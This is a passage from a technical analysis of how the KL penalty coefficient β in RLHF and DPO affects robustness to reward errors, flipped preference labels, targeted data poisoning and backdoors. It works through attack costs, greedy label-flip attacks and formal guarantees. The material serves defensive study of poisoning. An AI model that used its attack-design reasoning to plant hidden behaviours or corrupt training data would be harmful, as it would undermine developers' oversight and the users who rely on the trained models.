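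Suppose contamination overstates the reward by 10 on a set of responses with a total reference probability of one in a million, and leaves all other rewards correct. At β = 1, the logarithmic term is only 0.02, whereas the earlier bound gives $R^2/(8\beta) = 12.5$. If the set has reference probability $q$, some β gives a better guarantee than almost no penalty whenever $K$ is below $\log(1/q)$. In this example the threshold is 13.8 nats, compared with 2 under the earlier bound.

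The protection ends abruptly as β falls. If all responses are actually equally good, the contaminated policy gives one of the overrated responses 2.2% of the time at β = 1, about half the time at β = 0.72, and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.5. The turning point is near the size of the error divided by $\log(1/q)$, so predicting it requires estimating the reward's error on responses that hardly anyone has seen. If the errors have heavy tails, there may be no turning point, because the average of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$ can be infinite at every β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that the KL penalty does not mitigate errors of that kind.

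An attacker can also avoid this protection by promoting something the reference policy already does fairly often, such as recommending a particular brand. If the reference policy produces the promoted responses 10% of the time, $\log(1/q)$ is 2.3 nats, which is hardly better than the limit from the range alone.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses separate coefficients for limiting the policy's distance from the reference policy and for guarding against an uncertain reward. It notes that the two coefficients need not be equal, although its method sets them equal for simplicity. In ordinary RLHF, β serves both purposes.

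### Random flips and reversed preferences

To see the effect of β on actual labels, suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the good one has a true reward higher by 1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) works out the general two-response case. With an even reference policy, the probability of the good response is $\sigma(g/\beta)$, where $g$ is the learned reward gap.

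With clean labels, annotators prefer the good response 73.1% of the time. If 20% of labels flip at random, the share falls to $0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.269$, or 63.9%. The reward gap that fits this share is $\log(0.639/0.361) = 0.57$. If every label flips, the learned gap is −1. The table gives the probability that the optimal policy chooses the good response.

| β | Clean labels | 20% random flips | Every label flipped |
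|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.997 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.514 | 0.475 |

Random flips never reverse the choice here. Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.57, and since the policy depends only on $g/\beta$, this has the same effect as multiplying β by 1.76. Random noise therefore already keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, and raising β adds to the effect. A *lower* β would offset the smaller gap. At β = 0.57, the good response gets a probability of 0.73, the same as with clean labels at β = 1.

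The change of scale depends on the true gap, however, so no single adjustment of β corrects all pairs. Flipping 20% of labels acts like multiplying β by 1.67 for nearly equal responses and by 2.47 for a true gap of 3. The learned gap cannot exceed $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$, however large the true gap, because at least a fifth of the labels favour the worse response. Gap-dependent flips are easier to correct because they rescale every gap by the same factor ω.

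The argument also assumes that each pair has enough labels to show which response most annotators prefer. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a response that 51% of annotators prefer, which a policy trained with no penalty would choose every time. That is the right choice if the other 49% are mistakes, but a poor one if they reflect a real minority opinion. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which can't show what the majority prefers. If a single label has a 27% chance of favouring the worse response, flipping 20% of labels raises that chance to 36%. A penalty could help against this kind of error by keeping the policy from fitting individual labels too closely, but we can't work out how much it would help from the exact optimum, which assumes unlimited data.

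Under a full reversal, however, the policy almost never gives the good response at β = 0.1. At β = 10, it does so 47.5% of the time, so the harm is nearly gone, but clean labels would have raised the probability only to 52.5%. At every β in the table, the reversal lowers the probability by exactly as much as correct labels would have raised it. A larger β reduces both changes equally.

The same example shows that the KL bound is accurate for strong penalties and loose for weak ones. Reversing a gap of 1 requires an error with a range of 2, so the bound is $0.5/\beta^2$. At β = 10, both the bound and the true divergence are 0.005. At β = 1, the bound is 0.5 and the true divergence is 0.46. At β = 0.1, the bound is 50 and the true divergence is 10.

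Real reference policies seldom give two responses similar probabilities. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's probability, perhaps because responses of different lengths have very different probabilities. If the reference policy prefers the good response by 99 to 1, reversed labels with a gap of 1 overturn that preference only when β is below about 0.22. The same threshold applies when correct labels must overturn a 99 to 1 preference for the bad response, so the penalty makes the reference policy's preferences harder to change whether they are right or wrong.

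### When an intermediate β is best

Raising β weakens the effects of correct and corrupted preference data together, so an intermediate value can be best only if the two effects respond differently to β. The derivative of the optimal policy's expected true reward with respect to $1/\beta$ is the covariance between the true and learned rewards under that policy, averaged over prompts. Weakening the penalty therefore helps as long as responses with higher learned rewards also tend to have higher true rewards. If the best β lies strictly between zero and infinity, this average covariance is zero there.

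*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses a zero-covariance condition of this kind to tune a sampling method that draws several responses and picks one, favouring those with a high learned reward. The paper distinguishes four patterns in true reward as optimisation gets stronger: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. An intermediate penalty is best only when true reward rises and then falls.

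A small example produces it. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 10% of prompts, and the reference policy is even between two responses on every prompt. On the clean prompts, training has learned a gap of 2 in favour of the good response. On the poisoned ones, it has learned a gap of 0.5 in favour of a harmful response. Each good response counts 1 and each harmful one counts −10, so the average payoff is

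$$0.9\,\sigma(2/\beta) - \sigma(0.5/\beta)$$

The table shows this payoff and the payoff when the two gaps are swapped, meaning training has learned the poison more strongly than the correct preferences.

| β | Weakly learned poison | Strongly learned poison |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 10 | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.23 |
| 0.76 | 0.18 | −0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
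| Near zero | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With the weakly learned poison, the payoff peaks near β = 0.76. At that value, the policy gives the good response on 93% of clean prompts but the harmful one on only 66% of poisoned prompts. Lowering β further adds few good responses on clean prompts, where the rate is already close to 100%, but continues to increase the rate of harmful responses on poisoned prompts.

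With the strongly learned poison, no finite β is better than leaving the model at the reference policy. The harmful response is always at least as likely on poisoned prompts as the good response is on clean ones, and both probabilities are at least one half, so the payoff cannot exceed −0.05. As β decreases, the payoff falls and then recovers. The β of 0.76 that was best against weak poison is now close to the worst choice.

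The size of the benefit also depends on how bad the harm is. If a harmful response counted −1 instead of −10, the best β against the weak poison would be about 0.37, with a payoff of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for a β near zero.

The applicable column depends on how consistently the labels favour each response. A learned gap of 0.5 means that 62% of labels favour the response, and a gap of 2 means 88%. In the earlier example of a topic with 150 unanimous pairs, the 76 flips that give the wrong answer a majority produce a learned gap of only 0.03. Flipping 132 pairs, still only 1.3% of the dataset, raises the gap to 2. Planted labels can be unanimous, whereas honest annotators often disagree, so the strongly learned case is plausible for targeted poisoning. The poisoned column hardly applies to random flips, because flips at a rate below 50% leave the majority preference intact.

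The effective β may also differ from the nominal one, because some training runs periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds of exact optimisation, each using the previous round's policy as its reference, have the same optimum as one round with $\beta/k$. By the sensitivity formula, a reward error $\delta$ that persists through all the rounds multiplies probabilities by $\exp(k\delta/\beta)$, so five rounds at β = 0.5 are as exposed to contamination as one round at β = 0.1. The paper's experiments confirmed the equivalence for the learned reward, but resets gave a significantly higher true reward than a lower β. The exact optimum cannot explain this difference, which the paper analyses through training dynamics.

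## How β acts during DPO training

DPO approaches the exact optimum by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, but training often stops well short of that optimum. β scales the gradient, which changes how fast each pair moves the model, and sets the margin at which a pair stops having much effect. These effects oppose each other, so the same increase in β can make a model more or less vulnerable to flipped labels, depending on when training stops.

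### What one flipped label does to the gradient

Most of the theory treats a simplified model, the log-linear policy. Each response has a fixed list of numbers $\psi(x,y)$ describing it, its features, and training adjusts only the weights θ on those features:

$$\pi_\theta(y|x) \propto \exp\big(\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)\big)$$

For pair $i$, let $v_i = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the feature difference between the two responses. If the reference policy has weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the log-ratio margin is $\Delta_i = (\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}) \cdot v_i$. The gradient of the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_i)$ is then $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_i)\,v_i$. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the margin, and the gradient becomes $+\beta\,\sigma(\beta\Delta_i)\,v_i$. Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, the difference between the two gradients is

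$$g_i^{\text{flip}} - g_i = \beta v_i$$

Flipping a preference label changes the gradient by the same amount throughout training, because the change doesn't depend on the current weights. Yang and colleagues prove this in their May 2026 attack paper and use it to design an attack. The attacker picks a target policy, computes the gradient of the clean loss there, and looks for a set of flips that cancels it. Adding a quadratic penalty to the log-linear loss gives it a unique optimum, and a set of flips that cancels the gradient exactly makes the target policy that optimum.

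Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but a greedy search can do well by repeatedly flipping the pair whose contribution best aligns with the gradient still to be cancelled. The researchers tested this on 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), using a target built to be reachable with seven flips. The search found exactly those seven. After retraining, the attacked policy was about 19 times further from the clean policy than from the target.

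Targets are harder to reach when they weren't designed to be reachable. In their later paper on defences, Yang and colleagues aimed the greedy attack at the mirror image of the clean policy, using 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. Flipping 5% of the labels left almost 70% of the target gradient uncancelled, while flipping 30% left between 10% and 17%.

In two-stage RLHF, the corresponding shift for a linear reward model is $v_i$, with no β. Unlike in DPO, where β acts directly on the labels, here β enters only when the policy trains against the finished reward, so it cannot limit how badly flipped labels corrupt the reward model.

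### Early and late in training

How far a flipped pair moves the weights depends on the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. For one pair the curvature is $\beta^2\sigma(\beta\Delta_i)\sigma(-\beta\Delta_i)\,v_iv_i^\top$, which scales with β², while the change a flip makes to the gradient scales with β. At convergence, the weights have moved by roughly the change in the gradient divided by the curvature. $K$ flips among $N$ pairs change the average gradient by about $\beta K/N$, so they move the weights by about $K/(N\beta)$, up to constants that depend on the features.

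The 1/β factor is exact when the loss has a finite optimum and no extra penalty. The DPO loss depends on the weights only through the product $\beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$, so for a given dataset, clean or poisoned, the same value of this product minimises the loss at every β. Doubling β therefore halves the distance between the clean and poisoned optima. The KL divergence between two log-linear policies is at most half the squared distance between their weights, so this bound falls as 1/β², the same rate as in the exact-optimum analysis.

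Early in training, curvature hardly matters. If $T$ steps with learning rate η simply add up the pushes, the displacement is about $\eta T\beta K/N$, and doubling β doubles the damage. A stability bound in the Yang and colleagues defence paper covers both regimes. If an attack shifts the gradient by at most $B$, and the curvature is at least μ, then after $T$ steps the attacked weights are no further from the clean ones than

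$$\frac{B}{\mu}\Big(1 - (1-\eta\mu)^T\Big)$$

For small $T$ this is about $\eta T B$, which grows with β. For large $T$ it approaches $B/\mu$, which shrinks as β grows. The changeover comes after roughly $1/(\eta\mu)$ steps, and because μ contains a factor of β², reducing β tenfold delays it about a hundredfold. If β is lowered and the learning rate stays the same, training may end before the changeover. Until then, updates from correct labels also scale with β, so a small β protects the model as a small learning rate would, by making it learn less.

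According to the attack paper, an attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips to reach a target exactly, where $g^\dagger$ is the clean gradient at the target. Yang and colleagues observe that a smaller β weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed $g^\dagger$ may take more of them. But $g^\dagger$ also depends on β, so a larger β does not necessarily reduce the number of flips needed. Suppose all $N$ pairs are identical, their clean labels are unanimous, and the attacker wants a margin of 2 nats in favour of the wrong response. Setting the gradient to zero shows that the attacker must flip a fraction $\sigma(2\beta)$ of the labels, which rises from 55% at β = 0.1 to 88% at β = 1.

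The answer changes again if training includes a quadratic penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$, as in the theory of Yang's group and that of Nika and colleagues. The penalty's curvature does not shrink with β, so at very small β the penalty outweighs the labels. With one feature of size 1 and λ = 0.001 per pair, reaching the same target requires 57% of the labels at β = 0.1 and about 70% at β = 0.01, and no share of the labels is enough at β = 0.001.

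When Yang and colleagues attacked 30% of the SHP labels at β = 1, adding such a penalty cut the KL divergence from the clean policy from 0.110 to 0.043. When they attacked only 5%, the penalty raised the divergence from 0.015 to 0.030, because it moved the policy more than the attack did.

### A single flipped pair from start to finish

The two regimes are easiest to see for one flipped pair on its own. Let $m$ be the margin that training has given to the wrong response, and let $k$ be the squared length of $v_i$. Under gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $m$ grows at the rate $k\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$. Writing $u = \beta m$ turns this into $(1+e^u)\,du = \beta^2 k\,dt$, and integrating from the start of training to time $T$ gives

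$$u + e^u - 1 = \beta^2 kT$$

Here $T$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The table gives the resulting margin $m$ in nats.

| β | kT = 1 | kT = 100 | kT = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 44 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.4 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 6.9 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

At $kT = 100$, vulnerability peaks near β = 0.3, where the margin $m$ is 6.9 nats and the odds of the wrong response are multiplied by about 1,000. A developer who raises β from 0.1 to 0.3 as a precaution therefore makes the model more vulnerable, and even β = 1 leaves the margin slightly larger than at β = 0.1. For any $kT$, the margin is largest when $\beta m$ is exactly 2, which gives β ≈ 2.9/√(kT). Training for 100 times as long moves the peak to one-tenth the β.

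The same equation applies to a correctly labelled pair, so the β at which a single flipped pair does the most harm is also the β at which the model learns most from a single correct pair.

Kruzhilov found evidence of this peak in a real language model by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset with plain stochastic gradient descent. The KL divergence from the reference reached 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and at β = 0.0005 the model barely moved. A denser sweep put the peak near 0.0028. His explanation is that a pair stops moving the model once its slope, $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, falls below some tolerance τ that stands for gradient noise and limited training time. If β is below 2τ, the slope is too small from the first step. The usual β of 0.1 is far above the peak in this set-up, in the range where a larger β keeps the model closer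 to the reference. The peak should move with the learning rate and the length of training, however. Kruzhilov used only ordinary data and leaves noisy and adversarial labels to future work.

The loss curve does not show which side of the peak a run is on, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. In one comparison on UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov doubled β from 0.01 to 0.02 and halved the learning rate. The two runs had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points.

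His remedy is to divide the loss by β, which under plain gradient descent is the same as dividing the learning rate by β. The optimum stays the same, but the initial speed no longer depends on β. In the single-pair example the right-hand side becomes $\beta kT$, and at $kT = 100$ the margins for the five values of β are 44, 22, 11, 4.6 and 1.2 nats. The peak disappears because it came from changing β while holding the learning rate fixed. The same effect could be present in other experiments that sweep β this way.

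### Adam and RMSprop

Language-model training mostly uses adaptive optimisers such as RMSprop, Adam and AdamW, which divide each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size. If β multiplies every gradient, it also multiplies this average, so it cancels out. The parameters' movement early in training then depends much less on β, and the regime in which a larger β does more damage largely disappears.

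The cancellation is incomplete. Kruzhilov found that AdamW runs on UltraFeedback still made little progress when β was very small. Adam adds a small constant to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which would slow training once the gradients are tiny.

Adaptive scaling also does not change the *relative* weight of different pairs. Suppose the model favours the right response by 5 nats on two pairs, one labelled correctly and one flipped. The flipped pair's weight in the DPO gradient, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, is larger by a factor of $e^{5\beta}$, which is 1.6 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 1. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes the same effect in a related loss without a reference policy. It reports that raising β makes the gradient fade faster on well-separated pairs and strengthens it on pairs the model ranks against their label. Flipped pairs tend to be in the second group. Late in training, wrong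 labels can therefore account for much of each update when β is large. A large β also keeps margins smaller, so the ratio in practice is probably below 148.

### When every label agrees

The converged regime requires the loss to have a finite optimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the loss often has none. If annotators always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty weakens gradually as agreement grows. The optimal margin is 2.2/β at 90% agreement, 4.6/β at 99%, and unbounded at 100%.

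In finite data, the labels for a pair often agree perfectly even when people disagree about which response is better. If 80% of people prefer one response, three annotators will be unanimous 52% of the time. When each pair has only one label, every pair is unanimous by default, so a model flexible enough to fit each pair separately is fitting unanimous labels throughout, including on the flipped pairs.

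Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with three responses. They labelled each of the three possible pairs once, consistent with a single ranking, and trained with Adam for 18,000 steps. DPO produced a policy that always chose the top-ranked response at every β they tried.

Two-stage RLHF should hold up better than DPO because its reward models underfit. Their scores never reach the infinite gap needed to fit unanimous labels exactly, partly because engineers regularise them. The reward therefore stays finite, and the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. The two methods are equivalent only when a finite optimum exists.

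In their defence paper, Yang and colleagues approach the same problem through curvature, which vanishes as the weights move further in a direction that satisfies every label. Without a positive lower limit on curvature, the stability bound fails. They construct a worst-case example, with a completely flat loss and a constant push, in which the gap between clean and attacked weights grows in proportion to the number of steps. With the DPO loss, the push fades, and the single-pair margin eventually grows only like $\log(\beta^2 kT)/\beta$.

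This argument fits backdoors well, because the planted labels all favour the harmful answer and no clean pair contains the trigger to counter them. If the model can distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones, its optimum at any β is to give the harmful answer every time the trigger appears. Random flips on an ordinary topic don't have this effect, because correct labels on similar pairs outnumber them and keep the optimum finite.

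The number of planted pairs affects only how fast this happens. If $K$ of the $N$ pairs are identical planted pairs with a feature that no other pair has, their margin follows the single-pair equation with $kT$ multiplied by $K/N$. The margin therefore takes a hundred times as long to reach a given value when 1% of the data is poisoned as when all of it is.

So the stopping time limits the damage from a consistent backdoor, and no finite β does so permanently. But β has a large effect on how long the backdoor takes to reach a given margin. The table shows the training time needed for a margin of 10 nats, calculated from the single-pair equation.

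| β | kT needed for 10 nats |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,100 |
| 0.1 | 270 |
| 0.3 | 250 |
| 1 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 2 × 10²⁰ |

Under plain gradient descent, β = 5 would prevent the model from learning a 10-nat margin from wrong labels in any realistic training run, but it would also prevent it from learning that margin from correct ones. With Adam, the model could reach the margin much sooner, because Adam's rescaling counteracts the shrinking gradient. If Adam kept every step the same size, the time needed would not depend on β. The toy runs, in which β made no difference to DPO under Adam, are at least consistent with this.

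### What IPO's squared loss changes

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Under IPO's quadratic loss, the margin stops at $1/(2\beta)$ when labels are unanimous. If the reference policy is even between two responses, the preferred one gets a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also notes that the quadratic loss discourages log-ratios from straying far from the reference, whereas the minimiser of DPO's loss on a finite dataset lacks that property. For a planted pair under gradient flow, the IPO margin at training time $T$ is $(1-e^{-2kT})/(2\beta)$. This margin falls as β rises, whenever training stops, so raising β limits how strongly the policy learns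 a backdoor.

A drawback of IPO is that it sets the same target margin for every pair with a single label, whether the preference was overwhelming or nearly a tie. The loss also pulls the margin back down when it exceeds the target, even if the pair is labeled correctly.

IPO is also more sensitive to outliers than DPO, much as the mean is more sensitive to them than the median. IPO's gradient keeps growing with the size of the disagreement between model and label, while DPO's levels off. For example, at β = 0.1, a flipped pair on which the model favours the right response by 20 nats has five times the weight in IPO's gradient of a flipped pair on which the model is neutral. In DPO's gradient, it has 1.8 times the weight.

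A bounded margin also does not keep the whole policy near the reference. Both responses in a pair can become less likely while the margin between them stays at its target, and the loss does not directly constrain the policy on prompts outside the dataset. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that DPO and IPO, both trained on HH-RLHF, lost significant accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. The paper attributes this to KL regularisation failing in both methods. Its own method, which adds an explicit penalty, kept its scores.

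### From log-linear policies to neural networks

Some of these results carry over to real language models. The starting gradient is proportional to β for any differentiable policy, and Kruzhilov's measurements matched this to within about 2% across a twentyfold range of β. The argument about unanimous labels also holds for any policy that can fit all the labels, whether or not it is log-linear.

The flip identity survives in a weaker form. Yang and colleagues show that for any differentiable policy, a flip shifts the gradient by

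$$\beta\,\nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}$$

This is exact, but the vector now changes as the model trains. An attacker can still choose flips that cancel the gradient at a target, but training may not end there, because a neural loss can have many stationary points. A nearly cancelled gradient also no longer guarantees that the policy is close to the target. The 1/β law for the distance between optima and the stability bound are proved only for log-linear policies. The single-pair equation holds for a network only while $k$ stays roughly constant.

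Approximating the network by a linear model around its starting parameters is one way to connect the two cases. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this approximation, with the gradients at the start, multiplied by β, as the features. If the linear model can satisfy every label at once, the direction of the parameter update converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin. Multiplying all the features by β does not change that direction, so in this approximation very long training moves the parameters the same way at every β. It also satisfies the planted labels along with the correct ones. The result builds on *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), which notes that convergence to this direction is specific to gradient descent and that Adam changes it. The approximation is also least reliable for very long training, because growing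 margins eventually take the parameters far from where they started.

Direct tests on neural policies have been small so far. For their defence paper, Yang and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden units on top of fixed text representations and flipped 30% of the labels with a neural version of the greedy attack. Ordinary DPO ended 0.213 nats from the clean policy, and DPO with the quadratic penalty ended 0.141 nats from it. With 5% of the labels flipped, the penalty did more harm than good, as in the log-linear case. All these runs used β = 1, so they don't test whether the damage to a network shrinks as 1/β.

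## Formal guarantees against poisoned data

A formal guarantee must hold against every attack of a given size, including attacks that nobody has tried. Published theorems bound three quantities: the number of pairs an attacker must plant or flip, the change in the policy, and the loss of true reward. Most assume a linear reward model, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$, in which training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the features $\phi$ stay fixed. A reward model works this way in practice if engineers freeze the language model and train only the final layer.

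### The cost of adding poisoned pairs

Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who adds pairs to a clean dataset of $\bar n$ pairs, aiming to bring the trained model within a set tolerance of a target policy $\pi_t$. The attacker knows the clean data, the reference policy and the training method, and can write two responses with any feature difference. For RLHF with single-turn answers, they prove that some successful attack needs no more than about

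$$\frac{\beta^2\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \varepsilon'\big)^2}{s^2 G^2} + \frac{\bar n}{s^4}$$

pairs, up to a constant factor. Here $\varepsilon'$ is the attacker's tolerance in nats, and $s$ measures how well the clean pairs cover the least-covered direction of feature space. $G$ is the size of the average feature difference between the target policy and the policy that the attack produces.

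The β² comes from the closed-form optimum. The target policy $\pi_t$ is optimal only if the learned reward equals $\beta\log(\pi_t/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant, so doubling β doubles the reward that the attacker has to induce. The number of preference pairs used in the proof grows with the square of that reward.

This is an upper bound on the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs, so it does not show that the model is safe. The theorem describes one attack that works, but another might need fewer pairs. If the formula gives 10,000, the smallest successful attack might need 9,000 pairs or only 9. Raising β until the formula gives a million would still not rule out a small attack.

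The bound is also very loose. If each response's features have length at most 1, $s$ cannot exceed 4 divided by the number of features. With 4,096 features, as in Llama-2-7B, $1/s^4$ is over a trillion, so the second term is over a trillion times the size of the clean dataset, whatever the value of β.

### Lower bounds on the attacker's cost

A guarantee of safety needs a lower bound. Nika and colleagues prove one for DPO with the quadratic penalty λ described earlier, which acts on the policy's weights. Ignoring rounding, the attacker must add at least

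$$\frac{\lambda}{0.278}\Big(\|\theta_t - \theta_{\text{ref}}\| - \sqrt{\varepsilon'}\Big)^2 - \bar n$$

pairs, where $\theta_t$ holds the target policy's weights and $\varepsilon'$ is now a squared distance between weights. β does not appear.

A short derivation for an exact target shows why. At the optimum, the pull of the penalty balances the pull of the pairs:

$$\lambda(\theta_t - \theta_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_i \beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_i)\,v_i$$

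Taking the inner product of both sides with $\theta_t - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ turns this into

$$\lambda\|\theta_t - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{u_i}{1+e^{u_i}}, \qquad u_i = \beta\Delta_i$$

The function $u/(1+e^u)$ never exceeds 0.278, so no pair can contribute more than that. If β doubles, an attacker can get the same contribution by writing pairs with half the feature difference, so this limit does not depend on β.

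The bound subtracts $\bar n$ because every clean pair might help the attacker. With λ = 1 and a target 10 units from the reference policy, it implies that the attacker needs at least 359 planted pairs if there are no clean ones, but it gives no guarantee once there are 359 clean ones. Nika and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but argue that attackers' targets are usually far from the reference policy. Their upper bound for DPO does contain β, in the factor $\bar n\beta + \lambda$.

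They give no lower bound for RLHF, but the same derivation yields one if the reward model has a quadratic penalty on its weights with coefficient λ. The attacker needs at least $\lambda\|w_t\|^2/0.278 - \bar n$ pairs, where $w_t$ is the vector of reward weights that makes the target policy optimal. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, $w_t = \beta(\theta_t - \theta_{\text{ref}})$, so the first term grows in proportion to β². This bound is also useless when clean data are plentiful.

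In the earlier example of identical, unanimous clean pairs, the clean labels resist the attack. The attacker again wants a margin of 2 nats for the bad response, with no quadratic penalty, but now adds pairs instead of flipping labels. At that margin, each clean pair opposes the attack with strength $2\beta\sigma(2\beta)$, and each planted pair contributes at most 0.278 toward it. The attacker therefore needs 0.39 planted pairs per clean pair at β = 0.1 and 6.3 at β = 1, in both RLHF and DPO.

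A larger β can raise the true minimum number of poisoned pairs an attack needs, even in DPO, but honest annotators correcting a bad behavior in the model face the same increase. The minimum also depends on whether the attacker can write exaggerated pairs. An attacker who could only add reversed copies of the original comparison would need $e^{2\beta}$ pairs per clean pair, or 1.2 at β = 0.1 and 7.4 at β = 1.

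### Whether DPO is harder to poison than RLHF

Nika and colleagues combine their bounds to show that poisoning DPO takes at least κ times as many pairs as poisoning RLHF. They conclude that the further the target is from the reference policy, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference, compared with RLHF.

The value of κ depends heavily on the clean data. With shared features, an exact target and no clean pairs, κ is $1/\beta^2$ at any distance, so at β = 0.1 poisoning DPO takes at least 100 times as many planted pairs as poisoning RLHF. With λ = 1, a distance of 10 and only 100 clean pairs, κ falls to 0.36, which is too low to show that DPO is harder to poison. The comparison also gives both methods the same λ, although λ penalises reward weights in RLHF and policy weights in DPO. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for choosing DPO over RLHF on an ordinary dataset.

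### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

A randomised procedure is differentially private if changing one record in its data changes the probability of any output by at most a limited factor. This usually requires adding noise, but Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper on privacy that sampling from the KL-regularised optimum already has this property, because the optimum is a form of the exponential mechanism. That mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007, picks each output with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. RLHF multiplies this exponential by the output's probability under the reference policy.

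Let $c$ be the most that one record can change the learned reward of any response. The resulting errors span at most $2c$, so by the earlier limit of $\exp(R/\beta)$, one changed record alters any response's probability by a factor of at most $e^{2c/\beta}$. Half of the exponent comes from the response's own reward and half from the normalising constant. If an attacker changes $k$ records, we can treat the changes as made one at a time, so the factors multiply to at most $e^{2kc/\beta}$.

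The paper's limit covers a single changed record. A standard step called group privacy extends the limit to $k$ records, which turns a privacy result into a bound on poisoning. The bound applies to any set of responses, so if a model trained on clean data gives harmful answers with probability $p$, the poisoned model does so with probability at most $p\,e^{2kc/\beta}$.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the effect of one flipped label. If the reward weights have length at most $B$ and the $n$ pairs cover every direction of a $d$-dimensional feature space, the exponent for one flip is at most

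$$(2 + 2e^{2B})\,\frac{a\,d}{n\beta}$$

where $a$ is a constant that is smaller when coverage is more even. Take $B = 1$, $a = 1$, $d = 10$, $n$ = 10,000 and β = 1. One flip changes any probability by a factor of at most 1.017, and 100 flips by at most 5.4. A behaviour that occurs 0.1% of the time after clean training therefore stays below 0.54%. At β = 0.1, the limit for 100 flips is a factor of 19 million, which rules out nothing.

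For a behaviour with clean probability $p$, the bound reaches 1 and becomes vacuous when the exponent reaches $\log(1/p)$. The table gives the largest number of flipped labels, out of 10,000, for which the bound stays below 1 when $p = 10^{-6}$.

| β | 10 features | 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82 | 0 |
| 1 | 823 | 2 |
| 10 | 8,234 | 20 |

With thousands of features, the guarantee is nearly vacuous at ordinary values of β. More data would not strengthen it at a fixed contamination rate $\varepsilon$, because the number of poisoned examples, $k = \varepsilon n$, grows in proportion to the dataset size $n$, and $n$ cancels out of the bound.

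The theorem also puts no limit on $c$ for a backdoor whose trigger appears in no clean pair, because the clean data do not cover that direction and so fail the coverage condition. The trained policy must also be close to the optimum. If it is within a factor of $e^h$ of the optimum on every response, both before and after the attack, the limit grows by a factor of $e^{2h}$. Nobody can check this for every response in a language model.

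Repeated sampling weakens the privacy guarantee, since $T$ answers can reveal up to $T$ times as much about a record as one answer. The bound on poisoning does not weaken with more samples, because it applies to the probability of each answer separately.

### Limits on the loss of reward

Other theorems bound how much contamination can reduce the true reward. Mandal and colleagues prove such bounds under strong contamination, where the adversary can rewrite responses as well as labels. Their method fits the reward model, drops the fraction ε of pairs that the model fits worst, and refits until the improvement is negligible. It then runs a separate algorithm that can learn a policy from corrupted data.

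When coverage is weaker, the method adds pessimism by building a set of rewards consistent with the data and searching for a policy that does well even under the least favourable one. This guards against unreliable rewards without a KL penalty, so β does not appear in the results. The method requires ε, or an upper limit on it, in advance.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) assumes an adversary who can inspect the data but change only the labels. It reduces both RLHF and DPO to estimating the weights of a logistic regression from corrupted labels. The table shows how the loss of reward grows with ε when the dataset is large.

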